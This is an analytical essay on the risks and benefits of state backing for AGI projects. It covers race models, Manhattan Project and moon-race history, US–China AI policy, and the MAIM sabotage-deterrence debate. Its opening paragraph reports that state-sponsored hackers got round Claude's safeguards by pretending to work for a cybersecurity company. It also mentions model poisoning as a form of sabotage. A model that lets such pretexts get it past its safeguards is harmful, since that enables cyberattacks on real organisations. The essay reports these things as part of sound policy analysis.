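State backing might also prevent harm by criminals and hostile governments. A foreign state that stole a powerful model's weights could use the model for cyberattacks or to control its own population. Better state security would make such theft less likely, but it would do much less to stop people from misusing a model through ordinary access. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The hackers had not stolen the weights, but had got round Claude's safeguards, partly by pretending to work for a cybersecurity company.

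Historically, governments have been far more dangerous than terrorists or criminals. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Other scholars think this is much too high, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the number of people killed by terrorists. Dictatorships did most of the killing, so this record counts both for and against state backing. It is a reason to keep dictatorships from stealing advanced AI, and a reason to fear a project that could turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

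AI might also make small groups more dangerous. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, yet its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed only about a dozen people, partly because the sarin was impure. A capable AI adviser might have helped it avoid its mistakes.

Whether a form of state backing reduces misuse overall depends on how much it changes the probability of each kind of misuse and how bad each kind would be. The table below compares three policies using invented probabilities. A serious case of misuse by outsiders counts as one unit of harm, and a seizure of power by the sponsoring government or its officials counts as *k* units. Each total is the expected harm in hundredths of a unit.

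| Policy | Chance of outside misuse | Chance of a seizure of power | Total if *k* = 1 | Total if *k* = 5 | Total if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra backing | 20% | 1% | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| Security help for several companies | 13% | 1% | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| Centralised project | 10% | 3% | 13 | 25 | 40 |

With these numbers, the centralised project is the best option only if a seizure of power is less than 1.5 times as bad as outside misuse. If a seizure is more than five times as bad, the project is worse than no extra backing. Security help is better than no extra backing in every column because it reduces one danger without increasing the other. A supporter of centralisation could reply that security help for several companies would stop far fewer thefts than the table assumes. If security help left the chance of outside misuse at 19 per cent, the centralised project would be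 better than security help for any *k* below 4.5.

The two dangers are also connected, because outsiders can steal what a government builds for its own use. The National Security Agency developed a tool called EternalBlue for breaking into Windows computers, and hackers published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals and organisations around the world. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack. A state project that developed AI for offensive hacking could increase the harm that outsiders do, even if it was harder to steal from than a private company.

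## What formal models say about races between states

State backing could make a race between countries safer by giving the leader time to be careful, or more dangerous by making its rival desperate. Several researchers have built mathematical models to work out when each effect is stronger. The models are too simple to predict how a real race would end, but they help show what arguments for or against backing depend on.

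### How a race reduces safety

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It works as follows:

1. Each developer has a certain capability to build AI.
2. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions cost speed, so a developer's speed is its capability minus its safety level.
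4. The fastest developer builds the first powerful AI and wins.
5. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. If it does not, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

A developer values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the developer minds a rival's safe victory. If enmity is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins. If enmity is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

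Suppose there are two developers who know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The laggard would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it let the leader win, it would get (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

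The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula.

### What backing does to the lead and to enmity

The table applies this formula to a state that backs its leading developer. The leads and enmities are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
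|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Backing increases the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Backing also increases enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The rival then closes half the gap | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so backing reduces the danger only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. In this example it increases the lead by a third, so enmity could rise from 0.5 to about 0.67 before the benefit disappeared.

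Aschenbrenner's case for a centralised project relies on the second row, while critics who expect China to respond with its own project worry about the last row. Armstrong et al. suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging into joint projects. This favours Belfield's allied project if rivals would find it less threatening.

In the model, the leader spends its whole lead on safety, because it fears a disaster as much as anyone and gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real government might use some of its lead to get further ahead, so in this respect the model favors the case for racing.

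### More developers and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and his co-authors choose each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners. The next table uses their formulas with a maximum of 3 and an enmity of 1.

| What each developer knows | Chance of disaster with two developers | Chance of disaster with five developers |
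|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

More developers usually make the race more dangerous because the leader's lead is likely to be smaller. With these numbers, the average gap between the top two is 1 with two developers and 0.5 with five. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports a similar result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

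Developers in the model have the least reason to gamble when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A developer that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too. When developers know everyone's capability, even a very capable leader cuts corners if someone is close behind. Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that real AI researchers were close to having no information about capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

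Both results have exceptions. If the maximum capability is 10 and developers know only their own capability, going from two developers to five cuts the risk of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because five developers are less likely than two to all be weak. When capability matters little and enmity is moderate, developers can be safer knowing each other's capability than knowing only their own. With a maximum capability of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, two developers have a 73 per cent chance of disaster if they know each other's capability and 82 per cent if they know only their own.

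### When the best developer might not win

In the original model, a tiny advantage in speed guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state with a speed advantage of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins about 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 per cent if *m* is 10. As *m* becomes very large, the leader's safety level approaches the value given by the earlier formula, lead divided by enmity.

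More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has more to gain by giving up a little safety. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In one simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, letting each state see the other's capability makes the race safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. A state that learns it is far behind may stop taking risks, and so may a leading state that had feared a closer race. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States built up its arsenal because it mistakenly believed it was behind.

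The results suggest that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy may be safer near the end. Governments would find this policy hard to follow because they would need to know how close the end was. The results also apply only to secrecy about who is ahead. Hiding what developers have learned about failures could still make every project more dangerous.

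In one extension of the model, both states run dangerous tests, so the loser's precautions matter too. This makes both states less careful, because each gives up speed to make its own tests safer but shares the benefit with its rival. In another extension, some states mind disasters more than others, as democracies might. A democracy would take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because the autocracy would cut corners. Aschenbrenner hopes that a democracy will win the race, but this result suggests that it might be less careful than usual while racing.

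### When safety research leads to greater risks

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows that better safety knowledge can make a race more dangerous, contrary to what most people expect. It models two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both sides.

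In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Two equally advanced states can both choose to deploy the weaker version if the most powerful version's risk is above about 20 per cent, but they always deploy the powerful one if its risk is below about 17 per cent. If both states are using the weaker version and safety researchers reduce the powerful version's risk from 21 to 16 per cent, both switch to it, and the risk of disaster from each deployment rises from 5 to 16 per cent.

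Safety research can backfire when states respond to it by deploying more powerful but riskier versions of a technology, an effect known as risk compensation. The effect stops once states already deploy their most powerful version at every opportunity, because they have no riskier version to switch to. Further safety research then reduces the danger. Bitter rivals reach this point sooner because they are willing to use very risky technology anyway, so safety research is less likely to backfire between them than between moderate rivals.

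This strengthens the earlier worry that generals might start using AI in weapons once researchers gave it a reliable off-switch. A large enough safety improvement still helps, so this is not a reason for governments to stop funding safety research. But a programme that makes a very dangerous system only somewhat less dangerous could do harm unless states also agreed not to deploy the system yet. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share such results, or try to make a less powerful system safer so that states will choose it instead.

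In their model, a race can also be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the two are close. A state that is far behind will give up, but one that is only somewhat behind may take more risks if it has a reasonable chance of winning and strongly fears defeat. If it caught up, it might become more careful, because it could build an equally powerful system more safely. A bigger American lead could therefore make China more reckless or make it give up, depending on how far behind it was.

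A little experimental evidence fits the idea that laggards are dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's previous move. Governments with intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons may behave very differently from people playing a game.

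### Can a greater danger stop a race?

Models published in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether fear of a disaster would make states slow down. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it would not, because the disaster cancels out of each state's decision. Suppose a state believes that its rival will deploy AGI if it waits, and that the chance of disaster is *q* whoever deploys. A disaster costs *D*, a safe victory is worth *W*, and losing safely is worth nothing. In simplified form, the state's choices are:

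- deploy first: (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*
- wait: −*qD*

The difference is (1 − *q*)*W*, which is positive however large *D* is. A frightening accident would therefore not stop the race unless it also changed what the winner could expect to gain. The paper recommends making developers liable for disasters and sharing the prize so that coming second is less bad.

This argument is valid if the rival will deploy whatever happens, but not if the rival would also wait, because waiting then avoids the disaster altogether. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that rival states will cut alignment work to the minimum, but this conclusion depends mostly on its assumption that they care more about relative capability than about safety.

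*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing for example the state of alignment research, rises steadily. If the more advanced developer goes above it, both face a continuing risk of disaster. When this risk is low, both race, and when it is high enough, they will not race forever. In between, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

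In the simplest version, going above the threshold creates a constant risk of λ a year. Racing at full speed makes both developers' profits grow at a rate of *b* a year, and the threshold rises at a fraction *g* of full speed. Two equal developers do better by staying at the threshold together than by racing together if λ is at least (1 − *g*)*b*. For example, if *b* is 20 per cent and *g* is three-quarters, the annual risk must be at least 5 per cent. Even then, each developer might be tempted to go above the threshold alone.

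Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely in this model, because developers who stay at the threshold can move faster and give up less profit. In Stafford and colleagues' model, however, states choose between versions that are all somewhat risky, so making one safer may tempt them to use it. Together, these results suggest that safety research works best alongside a limit on how far developers may go beyond what they know to be safe.

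The models also differ on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a developer can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In Armstrong's model, each developer chooses its safety level only once, so nobody can respond to a broken promise. A government that classified its project might calm a rival that would otherwise see how close the race was, but would also make it harder for the two to trust each other enough to slow down.

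Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give states a choice between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing. They find four possible situations:

- Both states pause because they fear a catastrophe so much.
- Both race. This is most likely when they are nearly equal.
- Both prefer a joint pause, as in the trust dilemma, but each will race if it expects the other to.
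- The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A joint pause is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. It is also easier when both sides are moderately uncertain whether superintelligence is possible, because neither can be confident that racing will bring victory. This uncertainty is especially awkward for a leader that uses its lead to slow down, as Aschenbrenner recommends, because its rival could then overtake it.

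### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each state as a single developer, but several American companies compete with each other as well as with China. The earlier formula gives a rough idea of why this matters. Suppose the leading American company is 0.05 ahead of a domestic rival, with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese developer, with an enmity of 0.5. It could choose a safety level of 0.6 without tempting the Chinese developer, but only 0.25 without tempting the domestic one. It chooses 0.25, so the risk is 75 per cent.

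Merging the American companies would then cut the risk to 40 per cent if nothing else changed. But if the merger raised Chinese enmity to 1 and China narrowed the gap to 0.2, the risk would be 80 per cent, slightly higher than before the merger. Forethought's researchers had a similar doubt about centralisation, because it might end the race between American companies but intensify the race with China.

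The models also provide little information about partial agreements, in which states limit some kinds of AI and continue to compete in others. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* examines one in which the laggard promises not to pursue a particular technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side benefits from keeping it.

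*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong's model assumes a disaster affects everyone equally. An accident might instead do most of its damage in the country that caused it. With the original lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the laggard gets 0.5 if the leader wins safely. If it also gets 0.5 when the leader causes a disaster, it will overtake only if its own chance of success is above 50 per cent. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls from 40 to 20 per cent. A disaster that mostly hurt other countries would have the opposite effect, since neither racer would have much reason to prevent it. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

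Nobody has measured the lead or enmity between the United States and China in the units these models use. A lead of 0.3 means the leader's extra capability adds as much speed as giving up 30 per cent of complete safety would. That equivalence cannot be calculated from benchmark scores or chip counts. Enmity depends on what a few leaders fear, and it could change after an election or a crisis. Decisiveness is also hard to measure, and states act on their beliefs about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could therefore make a race more dangerous even if the hype is wrong.

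## How rival states react to state projects

A government project can frighten a rival state into building the same thing, or it can join a race that would have happened anyway. If the rival would race anyway, a government that stays out gives up its lead and gains little safety. But if the rival races because of the project, the government has created the danger it wanted to avert. The atomic bomb and the moon landing provide one clear American example of each kind of fear, and the two races ended very differently.

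### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a response to Germany, which turned out not to be racing for a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany seemed interested. By mid-1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and kept only a modest research programme. The Americans did not know this and greatly expanded their project over the following months. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence team, found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were. The team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, described the search in his book *Alsos* (1947).

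The Manhattan Project continued after its original reason, the threat of a German bomb, had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944, is usually described as the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, August 1985), he wrote that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat heard late that year that Germany had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

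Rotblat thought that most of those who stayed on the Manhattan Project did so out of scientific curiosity. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers. The war with Japan was a real military reason to continue, so the project didn't continue only because it was already under way. But when people lost one justification, they easily found another, and an AI project founded to beat China might similarly continue after China had slowed down.

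The American project helped cause the Soviet one, though it was not the only cause. Soviet physicists were studying nuclear fission until the German invasion of 1941 interrupted them. In April 1942 one of them, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, which he took as a sign of secret weapons work. Soviet spies also reported such work. Stalin approved a small programme that September, but made it a top priority only after the Americans had proved that the bomb worked. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack on Hiroshima, he put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a committee with exceptional powers to obtain whatever it needed. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of this effort.

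The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, prompted the United States to develop a hydrogen bomb. Truman announced the decision in January 1950, and by the end of 1955 both countries had tested one.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had tried to prevent this. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it, as a first step towards international control, but they refused. At Potsdam in July 1945 Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. When the Americans did propose international control in June 1946, Soviet leaders would have had to accept inspections while the United States still had the only bombs. Bohr's approach might have failed too, since Stalin already knew about the project and wanted his own bomb. But the United States made its offer when its lead was most obvious, which was probably the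 worst time to ask the Soviet Union to stop.

### The moon race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The Soviet and American governments had both announced plans for satellites in 1955, so the launch should not have surprised the Americans. The rocket alarmed them most, because the Soviets had designed it to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Congress responded by funding science education and creating NASA in 1958.

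The Apollo race to the moon began more than three years after Sputnik, and its main purpose was prestige. On 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and within days a US-backed invasion of Cuba failed. On 20 April Kennedy wrote to Vice President Lyndon Johnson asking for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win". Kennedy proposed the moon landing to Congress on 25 May.

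Soviet leaders were slow to follow. They approved a programme to land a cosmonaut on the Moon only in August 1964, and its N1 rocket failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972. They then abandoned the programme and for many years denied that they had been in the race.

Losing the moon race embarrassed the Soviet Union but did not make it less safe, so Soviet leaders could start late, lose and stop. In 1945 they believed they had to build the bomb, because a country without it would be at the mercy of one that had it. Apollo was also a civilian project with a public goal, so the Soviets could see that it was not cover for a surprise attack. The two governments could also cooperate in limited ways. Kennedy suggested a joint expedition in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the moon.

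Even this milder race was dangerous for those taking part. In January 1967 three American astronauts died in a fire in their capsule during a ground test. Three months later Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed, after earlier unmanned flights had gone badly. Schedule pressure contributed to both disasters. The missile race also continued throughout the moon race.

Aguirre's choice of Apollo as the model for an AI programme makes most sense for technologies such as chip locks, which give no army an advantage. Calling an AGI project civilian would not make rivals treat it like Apollo. If the Chinese government thought that AGI could defeat its armed forces, it would respond as Stalin did in 1945, when he accelerated the Soviet atomic bomb programme.

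### China's response to American AI policy

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommended policies. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government released its own plan for global AI governance the same day. China thus presented itself as the more cooperative power. But its plan was probably not written in response to the American one, because the Shanghai conference is held every year and three days is very little time to write an international plan.

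China's summons to the chipmaker Nvidia on 31 July looks more like a reaction. The country's internet regulator told the company to explain possible security risks in its H20 chips, citing American politicians' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The AI Action Plan had also recommended exploring ways to verify where chips are. Chinese officials were responding to American control over the chips China bought, and showed no sign of responding to American spending on AI itself.

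In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70 per cent of the economy's relevant areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. This idea, too, was older, and first appeared in the government's annual work report in March 2024. In April 2025, three months before the American plan, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should mobilise the whole nation's resources for AI and become self-reliant. A State Council plan of July 2017 had already set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

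Chinese decisions are harder to connect to the Genesis Mission. China's science ministry started a programme on AI for science in March 2023, and the Communist Party adopted its proposals for the next five-year plan in October 2025, a month before Trump signed the Genesis order. Those proposals called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other core technologies. The policy behind the laboratories and computing clusters that followed therefore predates Genesis, though they could be mistaken for a response to it.

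It is too early to test whether China has changed its spending in response to the Super Intelligence Force, which was announced in October 2026. China's legislature approves the central budget each March, so a large change would not appear in the budget before March 2027. Officials could move money sooner through state banks or investment funds, but outsiders would struggle to work out why they had done so.

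### What China's state programmes fund

China's largest state programmes for AI pay for chips, computing and company investments. Three of the funds give an idea of the scale.

| Programme | Start | Announced size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National integrated circuit fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| National AI fund | 2025 | About 60 billion yuan | Investment in AI companies |
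| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | About 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, mostly from local governments and private investors | Start-ups in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields |

These figures are targets for capital, not yearly spending, and they partly overlap. Spread evenly, the venture fund would come to 50 billion yuan a year, or roughly $7 billion, across several industries. Since 2022 the government has also planned eight national computing hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap land and power.

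Most of this is industrial policy. It gives Chinese developers more chips and cheaper computing, which would help with AGI, but a government that wanted only to catch up economically might buy the same things. China would also have a strong reason to build its own chip industry even if no American agency funded AI, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Controls that deny China technology may therefore provoke more Chinese spending than grants to American laboratories do.

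### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

The United States and China also started to talk about the dangers of AI while increasing their support for it. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a Chinese spokesman confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two countries had made one notable earlier promise in 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

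The September summit in Washington had a slightly more definite result. The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost the same. Both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording, but said that it respected it, in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. It is unclear whether the November meeting took place.

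The channel still needs rules on what to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger for a report could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The US company-reporting requirement would resemble the early-warning system that Emil Michael is designing for the Super Intelligence Force. The task force was created to keep the United States ahead, but this system might also help it reassure China.

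Experts quoted by VOA expect little more than this. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. A hotline does not require either side to slow down or open its data centres, but it could prevent a disaster in which one government mistakes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

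The talks are also evidence that an American state-backed programme does not always end cooperation, since China agreed to them after the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission. But neither was a centralised project to build superintelligence, and the governments agreed to the talks as part of a wider trade truce, which could collapse for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

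In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict a much more forceful reaction to a bid for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

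They start from the same danger as Katzke and Futerman, that a state with sole access to superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Other states could not trust its promise not to dominate them, but they could attack its project fairly easily, because frontier AI needs huge data centres, fragile chip supply chains and company networks that skilled spies can enter. These states would therefore threaten sabotage, and a state that expected to lose its project would not openly seek dominance.

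On this view, an American Manhattan Project for AGI would be self-defeating, since China would see it as such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer that both sides agree on rules and each remain able to disrupt the other. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's temptation to attack mainly as a reason to avoid racing, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to use it as a deterrent.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning, in which an attacker secretly corrupts a model, to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. In principle, states might never take any of these steps, because the threat alone could persuade rivals to avoid provocative work.

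The deterrence plan known as MAIM requires states to know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that governments cannot easily observe each other's AI progress and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear that bad intelligence might lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and agreed ways of verifying what data centres do.

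That is a fair answer if the inspections exist. Until they do, a government with a policy of sabotage that cannot see what its rival is doing may be more dangerous than one without such a policy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might steal every detail of an American project and still not realise what it meant.

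Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, would work only if the danger became obvious while sabotage could still help. Hendrycks and Khoja propose deterring "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis replies that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections expect the process to take months to years, and that with better inspections states could choose an earlier limit.

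Threats of sabotage would also work less well if AI advanced very slowly. If China could keep up by copying American methods, it would have no need to attack. The United States might also expand its training runs in small steps, none of them large enough to justify a strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter, and point out that the United States has never said exactly what kind of cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. But American leaders would recognise a collapsed power grid at once, while Chinese leaders might argue for months about whether a rival's AI research had become autonomous enough to justify an attack.

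**Escalation.** Rehman and colleagues ask why a threatened state would stop at all. If it halts, it loses its project, and if it races and its rival sabotages it, it loses the same project. A simple calculation makes the point. Suppose that stopping is worth 0, winning is worth *V*, and the chance of successful sabotage is *p*. Let *c* be any cost of being sabotaged beyond what the state would have lost by stopping. The expected value of racing is then

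(1 − *p*)*V* − *pc*.

If *c* is zero, racing is better than stopping unless sabotage is certain. If *p* is 80 per cent, *c* must be more than a quarter of *V* to deter the state, and if *p* is 50 per cent, *c* must be more than *V*. Wasted data centres would account for some of this loss. Much of the rest would have to come from the threat of worse attacks, so a threat strong enough to deter would also carry a risk of war.

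Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Early, limited sabotage would show that state how seriously others took the danger. It would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky methods. If it hardened its project and refused to talk, other states would have better grounds for stronger action. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since the aim is to stop a project rather than punish its owner. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that early attacks would show other states' concern. A government that cannot tell Chinese sabotage from a ransom attempt or an ordinary fault will not learn what it did to provoke the attack.

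Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and, if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, and the result would be 39 per cent if each were ten points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower.

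MAIM also conflicts with the usual advice on security. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should not want American laboratories to reach the highest security level, because rivals could then no longer monitor their work and might turn from hacking to missiles. Even state help with security, which looks like one of the safest forms of backing, could therefore alarm a rival if it made a project too secure for the rival to sabotage. But laboratories that are open to sabotage are usually also open to theft, and a state that stole the model weights could use them to race.

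Other critics want to rely less on threats. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines what would have to change for deterrence to work. MIRI also recalls that its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. His proposal was meant to enforce an international moratorium, whereas MAIM would start with threats in the hope that an agreement followed. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience, because frightened great powers have sometimes started preventive wars.

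### Policy games

Researchers have used role-playing games to study how officials would respond to a real AGI project, since nobody can observe this directly. In RAND's Day After AGI series, players form a US National Security Council committee that advises the president. Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per session.

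Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario most relevant to state projects. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first heard from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

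Players often recommended responding to a Chinese state project with more American state backing, including capital investment, looser energy rules and access for AI companies to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Others, who worried more about safety, were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that players wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, since both the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement might be exaggerated.

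Because everyone in the game played the American government and RAND wrote China's moves in advance, the results cannot show how Chinese leaders would respond to an American project. The game also had no version in which the same Chinese effort was private, so we cannot tell whether players were reacting to the state's role or just to the news that China might develop advanced AI first.

In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers began developing in 2018, players represent large technology companies or governments such as those of the United States and China, and choose what to research, what to build and whom to work with. Its facilitators reported that, in 43 games over four years, players tried to gather as many researchers, chips and data as they could. Attacks on chip supplies in the game slowed AI progress without stopping it and made relations worse, which is discouraging for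 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The facilitators also concluded that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe usually required cooperation.

The facilitators described patterns from memory rather than testing a hypothesis, and the designers built the game around a race to advanced AI. Players who expect a race and will not suffer the consequences of a war may compete more readily than real officials. They may also cooperate more readily, since the person playing China does not have to answer to the Politburo.

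### Would there be a race without state backing?

The main reply to all these worries is that companies have already started the race. The Chinese moonshot that RAND imagined would cost $200 billion, just over a quarter of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. A Chinese official deciding how hard to compete has to consider these companies' spending whether or not Washington adds a few billion dollars.

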